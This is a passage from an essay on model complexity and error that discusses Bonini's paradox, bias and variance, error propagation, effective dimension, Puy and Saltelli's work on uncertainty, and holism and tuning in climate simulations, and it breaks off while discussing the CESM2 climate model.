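# Do complex models fail in ways nobody can explain? Model complexity, opacity and error

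## Models, complexity and the argument for keeping models simple

A model is a simplified representation of something that people use to predict it, explain it or make decisions about it. Maps, budgets, systems of equations, climate simulations and neural networks are all models, and so is a driver's rough mental picture of a journey. According to an old argument, people should keep models simple because each added detail makes a model harder to follow, until nobody can foresee or explain its errors. Neural networks are a difficult case for this advice because they are among the most complex models anyone has built, yet they often predict better than simpler ones.

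### Reasoning with a model

A driver who knows that the airport is thirty miles away and that the road allows about fifty miles an hour can use a simple model of the trip to work out that it will take thirty-six minutes. Philosophers of science call this surrogative reasoning. Model-based reasoning is the general name for drawing conclusions about a thing by working through a model of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, a person first learns how the model behaves by building and manipulating it, and then translates that knowledge into knowledge of the real thing. The translation can go wrong, because results don't always carry over directly. For example, an engineer who measures the water resistance of a ship model at one hundredth scale cannot simply multiply by a hundred to get the resistance of the ship.

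A standard scientific example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, which consists of two equations:

change in prey = a × prey − b × prey × predators

change in predators = c × prey × predators − d × predators

In the model, a is the growth rate of the prey, b the rate at which predators catch them, c the rate at which catches turn into new predators, and d the death rate of the predators. Both populations stay constant when there are d/c prey and a/b predators. If moderate fishing removes both kinds of fish at the same rate f, the balance moves to (d + f)/c prey and (a − f)/b predators, so fishing leaves more prey in the sea. Few people would guess this, but a reader can check it in two lines of algebra. Ecologists treat the model as a starting point and do not expect it to match any actual population.

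The four letters are parameters, numbers that somebody must measure, estimate or learn. Two parameters interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, raising d by 0.1 adds 10 prey to the balance if c is 0.01, and 100 prey if c is 0.001. Complexity, in the ordinary sense, is the number of a model's parts and of the interactions among them. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs and a hundred parts form 4,950, so interactions can multiply much faster than parts, although most pairs in a well-organised model do not interact.

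### Neural networks, and how to measure complexity

A neural network is a model whose parameters are learned from data rather than chosen by a person. The parameters start as random numbers. A training program repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It generates text by drawing a piece according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

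The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of code. It learns from about 32,000 first names and produces plausible new ones, such as "kamon" and "karia". The program is short, but its 4,192 parameters are already too many for a person to take in, and as the network grows, the parameter count grows much faster than the code. Changing the width setting from 16 to 160 adds one character to the code and raises the count to 318,400. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need much more engineering, but Karpathy says the core algorithm is the same.

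Theorists also use a measure that ignores both lines and parts. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, which *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) applies to models, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string:

K(x) = the smallest length(p) among all programs p that output x

A million zeros have a very short description length, because one line of code prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a long one, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Microgpt fixes the starting point of its random number generator, as the online guide *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains, so every run makes the same choices. For anyone who already has the file of names, its 200 lines of code therefore describe the trained network completely, whether it has 4,192 parameters or 318,400. Description length can also fall below parameter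 count when most of the parameters are zero. A model with a thousand weights, all but ten of them zero, has many parameters but is short to write down. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), a paper on models in cognitive neuroscience, counts this as an advantage of description length, but adds that the result depends on the encoding scheme the researcher picks.

The relevant measure of complexity depends on what a person wants to know. A person can learn how microgpt works by reading its code, but to find out why it produced "karia" and not "karla", they have to examine its 4,192 parameters and how they interact. The argument for simplicity is about explaining particular outputs like this one.

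### Bias and variance

The driver's thirty-six minutes leave out the traffic lights, which cost four minutes on an average day. No closer reading of the speedometer will put this right. It is a structural error, one that comes from the form of the model and not from the values of its parameters. Statisticians divide the error of a prediction as follows:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

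Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across samples of data, and it equals the average prediction minus the true average. Variance is the part that changes from sample to sample, measured as the average squared distance of the predictions from their average. Noise is the variation in the outcome that no model with the same inputs could predict.

Suppose the trip takes 38 minutes on half of all days and 42 on the other half, so the true average is 40 and the noise is 4. The driver sets the speed from one week of trips and gets an estimate of 35 or 37 minutes, depending on the week, so the bias is −4 and the variance is 1. A friend builds a detailed model with lights, weather and the day of the week. It is right on average, but a week of trips is far too little to set all its parameters, so it gives 34 or 46 minutes. After a year of trips, the driver's rule gives 36 every time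 and the friend's model gives 39 or 41.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, one week of data | 16 | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Detailed model, one week of data | 0 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Simple rule, one year of data | 16 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Detailed model, one year of data | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The simple rule predicts better than the more complex model with a week of data but much worse with a year of it, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer simple models in general. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, describes the same trade-off for scientific models: adding elements reduces the error from the model's form but also adds parameters whose values are uncertain. He also warns against settling the matter by counting parameters, since neural networks predict well with far more parameters than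 training examples.

### Valéry, Bonini and Wolfram

The French poet Paul Valéry remarked in 1942 that "a simple statement is bound to be untrue" and that a statement that is not simple is of no use (English version in *The Collected Works of Paul Valéry, Vol. 14*). People who build models still repeat the remark, but taken literally, both halves are too strong. The thirty-six-minute estimate is false, yet most drivers who rely on it will catch their flight. And a model can be useless either because nobody can compute its results, a problem computers have largely removed, or because nobody can follow them.

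The second complaint got its name from a doctoral dissertation. In the early 1960s Charles Bonini, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, simulated a hypothetical company on a computer. *The Role of Computer Simulation in Corporate Management* (Mazel, 1975) describes separate sub-models for manufacturing, industrial engineering, accounting and sales, with rules for prices, budgets and the pressure that managers felt. Bonini varied eight factors, each with two settings. For instance, the market grew either slowly with a three-year cycle or fast and irregularly, and the sales force either knew the inventory levels or did not. He ran 64 of the 256 possible combinations, each for 108 periods, or nine years of company life. He could report what the firm did but could not explain why, and wrote that "it is not possible to trace out the behavior pattern throughout the firm".

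William Starbuck, a fellow student who had abandoned his own simulation of a firm, turned this admission into a general proposition. He and John Dutton stated Bonini's paradox in two forms in 1971. The first is that a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. The second, which Starbuck repeats in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World* (2004), is that a model that grows more realistic becomes "just as difficult to understand as the real-world processes it represents". People tend to overlook that, in the second form, the model becomes no harder to understand than the world. Even a model that difficult has an advantage, because Bonini could run nine years of business in a short time, change one factor and run them again, which no one can do with a real company.

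A well-chosen 64 of the 256 combinations is enough to estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, provided that interactions among three or more matter little, so whether Mazel was right to doubt statistics based on only 64 runs depends on which 64 they were. An experimenter can thus learn how a change of settings will affect the firm without learning why. A more basic limit of the case as evidence is that Bonini's company did not exist. There was no real record to compare the model with, so the behaviour he failed to explain could not be classed as error.

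The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, reports the same experience from the natural sciences. After just a few extensions to a model, he writes, it is usually "almost impossible to tell where any particular feature of behavior really comes from". He had seen this happen to perhaps a dozen of his own models. Each began extremely simple, experts pointed out details it missed, and others added extensions until after a few years he could hardly recognise it. This is one man's recollection of models he mostly never published, and people often went on to use the extended versions with great success, which weakens it as evidence against complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns that cheap computing power may tempt scientists into building complex models on poorly understood assumptions. The predicted result is again a better fit to the data without a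 better understanding of the mechanism.

### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Put together from their remarks, it runs like this:

1. To make a model more complete, its builders must add parts, parameters and interactions.
2. Somebody must measure, estimate or learn each new parameter, and each value will be somewhat wrong.
3. Because the parts interact, an error in one changes the effect of others.
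4. A person can follow only a limited number of steps and interactions.
5. So beyond some size nobody can work out beforehand where the model will fail, or find out afterwards what made it fail.
6. People are better off with a model whose errors they can foresee and explain than with a more complete one whose errors they cannot.
7. Therefore people should keep their models simple.

Premise 4 is hard to deny. Premise 3 holds only to the extent that the parts interact, which good design can limit. The argument depends mostly on premise 6, which as it stands leaves out how often each model fails. A patient might sensibly prefer a model that misdiagnoses one case in a thousand for unknown reasons to one that misdiagnoses one in ten for reasons every doctor understands. The best choice may also depend on the job. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*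 (2023) raises the possibility that no simple model can adequately predict behaviour as complex as recognising objects, and allows that a scientist may want a neural network for prediction and a simple mechanism for explanation. Such cases are less of a problem for a weaker conclusion, like the advice in *Tradeoffs in complexity, abstraction, and generality* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, to start simple and add complexity as circumstances demand.

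The argument also treats three claims about complex models as one: that they err more, that their errors are harder to foresee, and that their errors are harder to explain afterwards. Any one can be true without the others. For example, the driver's rule has a large error, but a driver who knows about the lights allows for it by adding four minutes and arrives on time.

To test whether complex models make more mistakes than simple ones, someone has to run both on the same new cases and count the mistakes. Bonini's dissertation provides no evidence either way, and Wolfram's recollection suggests that complex models make fewer.

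Foresight has to be tested differently, by asking people to predict where a model will fail before they see its output. Simple models can also surprise people. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2005), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, recommends simulation because it reveals surprising consequences of simple assumptions, and the fishing result above came from two equations. Scorzato defends a version of this second claim for neural networks. He accepts that they predict well but argues that their complexity prevents any sound estimate of their reliability.

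Explaining a known failure means reasoning backwards to its cause. Starbuck cites studies of programmers in which understanding a program required inferring both what follows from given assumptions and which assumptions produced a given result. Bonini's admission concerns the second, backward kind of inference. Philosophers use the term opacity for the general condition behind it, a person's inability to know all the steps that matter between input and output. A test of the third claim must require more than an explanation that satisfies the investigator. In 1966 Starbuck spent a couple of weeks on puzzling correlations from a business game and arrived at a complete and logical explanation of them, then rechecked the calculations and found that his assistant had left out two minus signs.

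## How adding detail to a model can increase its error

Modellers who distrust a prediction often add processes the model leaves out. Famiglietti, Smallman and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal model complexity for terrestrial carbon cycle prediction*, describe this as the common response to uncertainty about the land's carbon cycle, where models' predictions often differ vastly. Adding a process can remove one error, but its parameters introduce others, so the model improves only if the addition removes more error than it introduces.

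### Omitted features and measurement error

David Leinweber described this trade-off in *Models, Complexity, and Error*, a 1979 RAND report for the US Department of Energy. He distinguished error of specification, or structural error, from error of measurement, which comes from the input data. A more complex model usually matches the real system better, which lowers its error of specification, though each addition tends to help less than the last. But measurement errors compound as the model does more calculations with the same imperfect data. Adding detail therefore lowers total error up to a point and raises it after that. Arbesman, who discusses the report in the newsletter *Cabinet of Wonders*, quotes Leinweber's conclusion that "weak data require simpler models."

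Leinweber based his chart of these errors on a 1968 article by William Alonso, a professor of regional planning at Berkeley. Alonso, in *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models*, combines them like this:

total error² = specification error² + measurement error²

Alonso compares a crude model, which has historically been wrong by about 30%, with a perfectly specified model that multiplies five measured quantities. If each measurement is 10% uncertain, the product has an error of about 22%, so planners should use the detailed model. In a country with poorer data, each measurement might be 20% uncertain, which would double the product's error to about 45%. The crude model's error would rise only to 40%, because most of it doesn't come from the data, so the crude model would be the better choice. Alonso asked whether the traffic and land-use models of the 1960s had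 already grown too complex to give the least error, and he stressed that he did not know.

The kind of calculation can affect a model's error more than the number of calculations. Take two measurements, 10 ± 1 and 8 ± 1. Their sum is 18 ± 1.4, a relative error of 8%, which is smaller than that of either measurement. Their product is 80 ± 13, an error of 16%, and their difference is 2 ± 1.4, an error of 70%. Alonso describes a typical highway model that predicted jobs, population and travel in a chain of ten steps and then subtracted existing road capacity from the predicted demand. That last subtraction could increase the error more than several of the earlier steps together.

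Ecologists call this tradeoff O'Neill's conjecture, after their colleague Robert O'Neill. According to Saltelli (2017), in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*, a model that is too simple misses important features and so errs systematically, while one that is too complex has so many estimated parameters that their errors make its results imprecise. As complexity increases, bias falls and variance rises. The conjecture is that a best level of complexity may exist between these extremes, but it gives modellers no way to find it. Kaiser, Buklijas and Gluckman (2021), in *Models and numbers*, add that extra detail makes a model more reliable only if the added processes are essential, well understood and reliably estimated. The tradeoff resembles overfitting, but overfitting happens only when a model is fitted to data, whereas measurement errors accumulate even in a model that nobody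 has fitted.

### A worked example

Suppose that the true value of some quantity is 1.5 and that a model estimates it by multiplying factors. Each factor is measured independently, and its measurements scatter around its true value with a standard deviation of 10% of that value.

The simplest model includes one factor, worth 1, and omits another, worth 1.5. Its predictions scatter around 1 with a spread of 0.1. Its typical error, the square root of its expected squared error, is √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51, nearly all of it from bias.

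A product that includes the missing factor has no bias, so its typical error equals its spread. The expected square of one factor is 1.01 times the square of its mean. Because the factors are independent, these expected squares multiply, and a product of k factors has

spread = mean × √(1.01ᵏ − 1)

With five factors, the spread is 1.5 × √(1.01⁵ − 1) = 0.34. The builders then add five more factors, each with a true value of 1. These factors contribute nothing to the answer, but the builders don't know that, so they measure each one, again with 10% uncertainty.

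| Model | Average prediction | Bias | Spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Two factors | 1.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Five factors | 1.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Ten factors | 1.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Going from one factor to five cuts the error by a third. Increasing the number to ten reverses most of that improvement, and an eleven-factor model would be no better than the one-factor model. The best model in the table has only the original factor and the missing one, so the other three factors in the five-factor model increased its error. Builders who knew which factors mattered would stop at two, but they usually have to guess.

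How fast the error grows depends heavily on how precisely each factor is measured. If each factor were only 1% uncertain, a product of a hundred factors would have a spread of 0.15, smaller than that of any model in the table.

### Why interactions multiply

The factors of a product interact, whereas the terms of a sum do not, and an interaction can involve any group of two or more parameters. A model with k parameters has 2ᵏ possible groups, because each parameter is either in a group or out of it. Leaving out the empty group and the k groups with a single member gives

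possible interactions = 2ᵏ − k − 1

Three parameters can form 4 different groups of two or more, five can form 26, and ten can form 1,013. The formula for this count comes from *Mind the hubris* (Puy and Saltelli, 2023). The chapter prints 1,024 for ten parameters, which also counts the empty group and the ten single parameters.

Puy and Saltelli add a geometrical illustration. If every parameter ranges from 0 to 1, the possible values of one parameter form a line, those of two a square, those of three a cube, and those of ten a ten-dimensional hypercube. Ten model runs at evenly spaced points are enough to sample the line. At the same spacing, the square takes 100 runs, the cube 1,000 and the hypercube ten billion. The largest ball that fits inside each shape leaves out the corners, which make up 21% of the square, 47% of the cube and 99.7% of the hypercube. Interactions tend to have their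 effects in the corners and edges, so a modeller who only tries settings near the centre will mostly miss them.

The illustration is convincing about the number of runs, but the word "corner" can mislead. With ten parameters, a setting lies outside the ball as soon as every parameter is 0.16 away from its middle value, which is not extreme. The number of possible interactions is also a poor guide to their importance. In the ten-factor product above, all 1,013 interactions account for about 4% of the variance, and the factors' separate effects account for the other 96%. Interactions are a danger mainly when the parameters are poorly known. If each factor were 50% uncertain instead of 10%, the interactions would account for about 70% of the variance.

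### Effective dimension

Since a model's parameter count can be so misleading, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, count only the parameters and interactions that matter. They give each parameter a range of plausible values, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and divide the variance of the output among the parameters and their groups. For a model with three parameters,

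S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃ = 1

where S₁ is the share of the variance that parameter 1 causes by itself, S₁₂ is the further share that comes from the interaction of parameters 1 and 2, and so on. The total effect of parameter 1 is the sum of all the terms that involve it, S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃.

From these shares they calculate a model's effective dimension in two senses:

- In the truncation sense, it is the number of influential parameters, those with a total effect above 0.05.
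- In the superposition sense, it is the size of the largest groups that a modeller has to include to account for 99% of the variance.

The ten-factor product has ten influential parameters, but its dimension in the superposition sense is only 2, because single factors account for 96% of the variance and adding the pairs brings the total above 99%. A purely additive model would have a dimension of 1, however many parameters it had.

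Both thresholds are conventions, and the 0.05 one can produce odd results. When a product goes from 22 equally uncertain factors to 23, every factor moves from just above the threshold to just below it. The number of influential parameters then drops from 22 to zero, even though the spread of the product keeps growing. For models with many parameters of similar weight, analysts need to check the count against the spread.

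Puy and colleagues generated more than two million artificial models to test whether a higher effective dimension generally goes with a more uncertain output. Each model applied curves to its parameters, drawn at random from a set of 13 that ranged from straight lines to shapes with several peaks. It then added up the results, sometimes including products of two, three or more of them. The researchers measured uncertainty as the spread of the output divided by its mean.

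Uncertainty tended to rise with the number of parameters when all possible interactions were switched on, but not necessarily when the larger ones were switched off. With the number of parameters fixed at 15, switching on larger and larger interactions still raised uncertainty. This agrees with Alonso's arithmetic, in which multiplying uncertain quantities compounds their error much more than adding them does. The sum of a hundred equal and independent items, each 10% uncertain, is only 1% uncertain.

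Puy and colleagues say that new parameters need not make an estimate more uncertain, and that models with different effective dimensions may have the same variance. They summarise their position as "model responsibly" and reject the slogan that simple is beautiful. Their simulation supports a general tendency towards greater uncertainty, which depends on how the models combine their parameters. It cannot show that the more complex models were less accurate, because artificial models represent nothing and there is no true value to compare their estimates with.

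### Nuclear waste, irrigation and epidemics

The same researchers also examined models built to answer practical questions. PSACOIN Level 0, a 1987 model, simulates radioactive material leaking from a waste repository into a surrounding buffer, then through the ground, and finally into water that people and animals drink. Of its ten uncertain parameters, 1 is influential for the waste, 2 for the buffer, 5 for the ground and 6 for the final stage, where people receive a dose. The dimension in the superposition sense rises from 1 to 2 and then to at least 4. The output becomes more uncertain at every stage, with the largest jump between the buffer and the ground.

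Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer rather than the dose that people receive. The advice may be sound, since a regulator can defend a limit on something the model predicts fairly well. But the leak is a different quantity from the dose, so switching to it does not improve the estimate of the dose or anyone's understanding of what happens in the ground.

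One irrigation model estimates how much water farmers will withdraw for a wheat crop. It starts from the water that a reference crop such as grass loses to the air, for which about 50 alternative equations exist. Two of the most popular equations can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. Researchers first ran the model with each of these two equations, then added a switch that picked one of them at random in each run. The switch raised the number of influential parameters only from 5 to 6, but it made the estimate of water withdrawals much more uncertain.

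This result favours the more complex model, the one with the switch, because its wide range represents the uncertainty more accurately. A modeller who settles on one equation gets a narrower range of answers by ignoring the disagreement among experts, without reducing it. Puy and colleagues likewise argue that choosing either equation overlooks an important source of uncertainty.

Comparing simple and complex models is easier in the epidemic case, because all three models, which researchers had used to explore how Covid-19 might develop, estimate some of the same quantities. The simplest divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and lets immunity fade. Another adds vaccination, and the most detailed adds different vaccination strategies. Their effective dimensions in the superposition sense are 2, 3 and, for most of the shared quantities, at least 4. The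 first two models had almost identical uncertainty, although the one with vaccination had the higher effective dimension in both senses. The most detailed model's results were much more uncertain, especially after the first 80 time units, when its runs diverged so much that researchers could no longer use them to identify the best timing for interventions.

### Whether a wider spread means a larger error

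All these measurements are of how much a model's results vary when its parameters change, not of how far the results are from what actually happened. Puy and colleagues chose models whose results can't be compared with real outcomes, and they acknowledge that a modeller in this situation can observe only the measurement error in O'Neill's trade-off. Their method therefore captures the error that increases with complexity but not the error that decreases.

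The worked example shows how much that omission can matter. The one-factor model has the smallest spread in the table, 0.10, but the largest error. The truth lies five standard deviations from its average prediction. A modeller who could not check the answer and chose the model with the smallest spread would choose the least accurate of the four.

Saltelli recounts that the safety assessment for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, relied on a program of 13 models and 286 modules. It assumed that water moved down through the rock at between 0.01 and 1 millimetre a year. Measurements published in 1996 found chlorine-36 from nuclear tests in the Pacific, which implied a speed of about 3,000 millimetres a year. The top of the assumed range was a hundred times the bottom, but the measured speed was about 3,000 times the top. A two-line calculation with the same assumption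 would have been just as wrong, so the case is evidence against trusting a range of results because it looks cautious, more than against large models.

In *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) study the models that governments use to plan power supplies and the move away from fossil fuels. They agree with Puy and colleagues that complexity makes a model's results more uncertain, but add that "system uncertainties exist whether we model them or not". If fifteen independent, normally distributed quantities affect an energy system, the chance that at least one ends up more than two standard deviations from its expected value is about even. Leaving twelve of them out of the model does not change that chance. They also note that uncertainties in practice are often correlated or bounded, or hardly affect the result, so simply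 counting them exaggerates the problem.

This objection is right about uncertainties that a modeller merely leaves out, but a modeller can also simplify by measuring the whole directly. The driver on the way to the airport could time the whole trip every day for a month and use the average. The traffic lights would be just as unpredictable, but the driver would no longer need an estimate for each one, because the measured times already include their combined effect. This does reduce error, but nobody has such a measurement for the dose from a future leak.

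Buede (2009), in *Errors associated with simple versus realistic models*, suggests the contrary hypothesis that simple models have a larger variance than realistic ones. He considers what a person could predict about a model's results before anyone has built it, so his variance includes the mistakes that builders might make. Puy and colleagues instead vary the parameters of finished models, so both can be right. Buede also expects the possible results of realistic models to form several separate clusters, depending on which mistakes the builders make, and a model in the wrong cluster may be badly wrong.

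*Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025), a study of simulations that follow a population person by person, gives some support to the worry about overly simple models. Its least complex model predicted people's employment only from their age and previous employment status. When the researchers included this model among the alternatives, the choice of model became by far the largest source of variation in the results, above all for groups that the simple model did not distinguish, such as mothers. Uncertainty in the estimated coefficients was negligible at the level of a federal state when the estimates came from large surveys. These results again show how much the models differ from each other, not how far each is from the truth. But they are what one would expect from Alonso's argument where data are plentiful, because little measurement error then accumulates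 and most of the error comes from what the model omits.

### How data restrain the parameters

Puy and colleagues treat the parameters of a model as independent. This is often the only option for a model that nobody can check, but it overstates the uncertainty in the prediction once observations are available. Suppose a model multiplies parameters a and b, and observations show that the product is close to 6. Then a might be 2 and b 3, or a might be 1 and b 6. Each parameter is very uncertain, but the prediction is good because an error in one offsets the error in the other. If a modeller drew the two values independently, a could be 2 and b 6, and the model would predict 12.

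In *Analysis of parameter error in a nonlinear model*, Mankin, O'Neill and Gardner (1980) took a model with only two variables and drew its parameters independently from within 10% of their expected values. The relative spread of the output could be ten times that of the parameters. They then kept only the runs that behaved acceptably at four points in time. This reduced the total error, and the parameters of the remaining runs turned out to be correlated. Even a two-variable model can therefore greatly amplify parameter error, but a few observations can remove much of that amplification without simplifying the model.

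Biologists call a model sloppy when a few combinations of its parameters determine its predictions and most others can vary enormously with little effect. Such a model can predict well even when most of its parameters are poorly known. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, argue that the number of components in a model matters less than whether data constrain its parameters. Some simulations of the fibres inside cells, for instance, contain hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins but follow only a few rules, and experimenters can often measure the parameters separately. Simulations of whole cells have far more free parameters, and modellers take many of the values from related organisms or from experiments under other conditions.

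However, more observations can make a model's results less certain. *Integrating Time-Resolved nrf2 Gene-Expression Data into a Full GUTS Model* describes a model of how chemicals damage zebrafish embryos, in which each new kind of measurement made both the parameters and the predictions more uncertain. Each kind brought its own variability and needed its own addition to the model. If that addition was partly wrong, fitting all the data required a wider range of parameter values. The researchers still saw an advantage in the added measurements, which exposed flaws in the model. The earlier version's results were narrower partly because it was fitted to fewer kinds of data.

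Gelens and colleagues also compare two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos, and the simpler one gives more precise estimates. The detailed model has 13 free parameters and represents the reactions among several proteins. The reduced model has three, because it replaces a group of reactions with a response curve that experimenters have measured directly. Both produce essentially the same rhythm of cell division. The researchers then asked which rates of making and breaking down one protein, cyclin B, would give a cycle of about 40 minutes. In 5,000 random versions of the detailed model, a broad range of rates fitted, since changes in the other parameters could compensate. The reduced model, which uses one measurement in place of many uncertain parts, allowed a much narrower range. However, it no longer shows which molecular reactions produce the response curve.

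## Why an error in a large simulation is hard to trace

A modeller who compares a simulation's output with a measurement may learn that the simulation is wrong without learning which part to repair. Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly for climate models. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that scientists can test such models only as wholes, and that this makes it extremely difficult or even impossible to understand them through their parts. If they are right, nobody can find out afterwards what made a climate model fail, and one half of premise 5 in the argument for simplicity is true of these models.

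### Testing a model as a whole

The argument extends an older idea, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself. Philosophers also call this idea confirmation holism. If a planet is not where an astronomer predicted, the theory of its orbit may be wrong, or the telescope may be faulty. The astronomer can check the telescope by pointing it at something whose position is already known. Lenhard and Winsberg doubt that climate scientists can check the parts of their models in the same way.

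A climate model combines sub-models of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, which contain smaller sub-models of processes such as cloud formation. The sub-models exchange results throughout a run, so a mistake in one affects the others' results. Modellers also build each new sub-model to work with the existing ones, and they keep some old parts because too much else depends on them. Lenhard and Winsberg say scientists have "analytic understanding" of a model when they can identify how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures.

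Their evidence that scientists lack this understanding comes from projects in which many research groups ran their models under the same conditions. O'Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, says that the first large project, begun in 1989, aimed to trace the models' strengths and weaknesses to particular sub-models. Its organisers later admitted they could not explain some of the errors, and subsequent projects postponed the aim or nearly dropped it. This is weak evidence that tracing errors to sub-models is impossible, because the projects could have fallen short for other reasons, such as a lack of observations to compare the models with.

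### Three practices that erode modularity

Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, offers a more general explanation. Engineers usually manage complexity through modularity: they build a system from parts that they can test and repair separately. Lenhard illustrates its value with the economist Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Hora builds assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten larger assemblies into a watch. Tempus adds one part at a time. Whenever a telephone call interrupts them, Tempus's whole unfinished watch falls apart, while Hora loses only the assembly he is working on.

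Hora's design also makes faults easier to find. If he can test every assembly separately, he needs at most 30 tests to find one faulty part: ten for the large assemblies, ten for the small ones inside the faulty large one, and ten for the parts. Tempus may have to test all 1,000 parts. Lenhard argues that simulations start out more like Hora's watches and become more like Tempus's because of three practices that modellers can hardly avoid.

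One reason is parameterization, the use of adjustable formulas for processes that a model cannot represent directly. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that may be 100 kilometres wide, but clouds depend on much smaller processes, so modellers use formulas to estimate the combined effect of these processes on each box. A typical set of cloud formulas has more than two dozen parameters. Most have no clear physical meaning, so nobody can measure them in a real cloud. Modellers have to judge their values by running the whole climate model and comparing its results, such as tropical cloud cover, with observations.

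Modellers then tune the parameters until the whole model matches known data. They usually change one parameter while keeping the others fixed, including any that are wrong, so the value that fits best may be one that offsets an error in another parameter. Lenhard does not regard this as cheating, because it is often what makes a simulation accurate. In quantum chemistry, for instance, formulas with few adjustable parameters were too inaccurate for chemists to use. Versions with many parameters became very successful, but the extra parameters made it hard to work out why they work.

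The third practice is kluging, or adding inelegant patches to make a program work. Lenhard visited a laboratory where chemical engineers simulated a large industrial column. They relied on commercial software that was known in their field to be poor, and they couldn't see its code. So they changed their own code until the combined program gave the expected results. If the supplier ever corrected the software, those changes could become errors.

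Lenhard finds the same kind of problem outside science. In 2014 the Red Bull Formula One team knew that software was making its engine perform badly but could not find the setting responsible. Lenhard presents these cases as typical but does not measure how common they are. He also accepts that holism comes in degrees, so each simulation needs to be investigated to find out how much modularity it has lost.

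### Errors that cancel

Tuning can make a correct repair look like a mistake. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 2 × 3 = 6, and a model tuned to match it calculates 3 × 2, which gives the right answer from two wrong factors. If a modeller then measures the first factor and corrects it to 2, the model's output falls to 4.

| Version | Calculation | Output | Output if the first factor rises by 1 |
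|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 × 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Original model | 3 × 2 | 6 | 8 |
| First factor corrected | 2 × 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Second factor corrected | 3 × 3 | 9 | 12 |

When two errors cancel each other, correcting only one makes the output worse, so a modeller who accepts only changes that improve the output will keep both. Testing changes in pairs would solve this, but a large model has thousands of pairs to test, and three or more errors can also cancel.

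The last column shows what happens in new conditions. When the first factor rises by 1, the true value becomes 3 × 3 = 9, but the original model gives 4 × 2 = 8. The errors no longer cancel, so the modeller learns that something is wrong, but not what. If the first factor doubled instead, the errors would still cancel, and both the true value and the model's result would be 12. A good match with past data is therefore weak evidence that each part is right, and a test in different conditions helps only if the errors stop cancelling there.

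### Errors in the code

The example contains no programming mistake, but large simulations have those too. Puy and Saltelli report that global climate models average about 500,000 lines of code. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), developed at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States, has about 1.3 million. Commercial software may contain 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines. At that rate, an average climate model would have 500 to 12,500 errors, and CESM 1,300 to 32,500. These estimates are extrapolated from commercial software, and Puy and Saltelli note that quality control is stricter in industry than in universities.

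Many programming errors never affect a result. Puy and Saltelli cite a calculation for a program of 20,000 lines with 10 errors per 1,000 lines. It assumes that the program runs only half of its code and that only a tenth of the errors can change the results meaningfully without anyone noticing:

20,000 × 10/1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10 harmful errors

If errors occur independently, the chance of having no harmful ones is well below one in ten thousand. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of errors that are harmful. If that share were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the expected number of harmful errors would be 0.1, and the chance of a wrong result would be about 10%.

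The model that Imperial College London used to advise the British government on covid-19 had about 900 parameters and 15,000 lines of code, written over roughly 13 years. Reviewers found several dangerous coding constructs, breaches of coding conventions, and instructions whose effect the programming language does not define. Puy and Saltelli do not report that any of these faults changed the model's forecasts, so the findings are more evidence of risk than of actual error. They also mention an algorithm used in hurricane forecasting, in which a bug could shift the output by 30%.

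### The climate models that warmed too much

Recent climate models are a good test of whether scientists can trace an error. A model's climate sensitivity is the eventual warming it predicts if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. According to Eos, a magazine of Earth and space science, models traditionally gave between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, but many of the latest ones gave more than 5 °C. One of these was CESM2, released in 2018, whose predecessors had given 4 °C or less. CESM2 simulated clouds over the Southern Ocean more realistically than its predecessor and reproduced the warming of the twentieth century well, so its higher sensitivity might have been an improvement.

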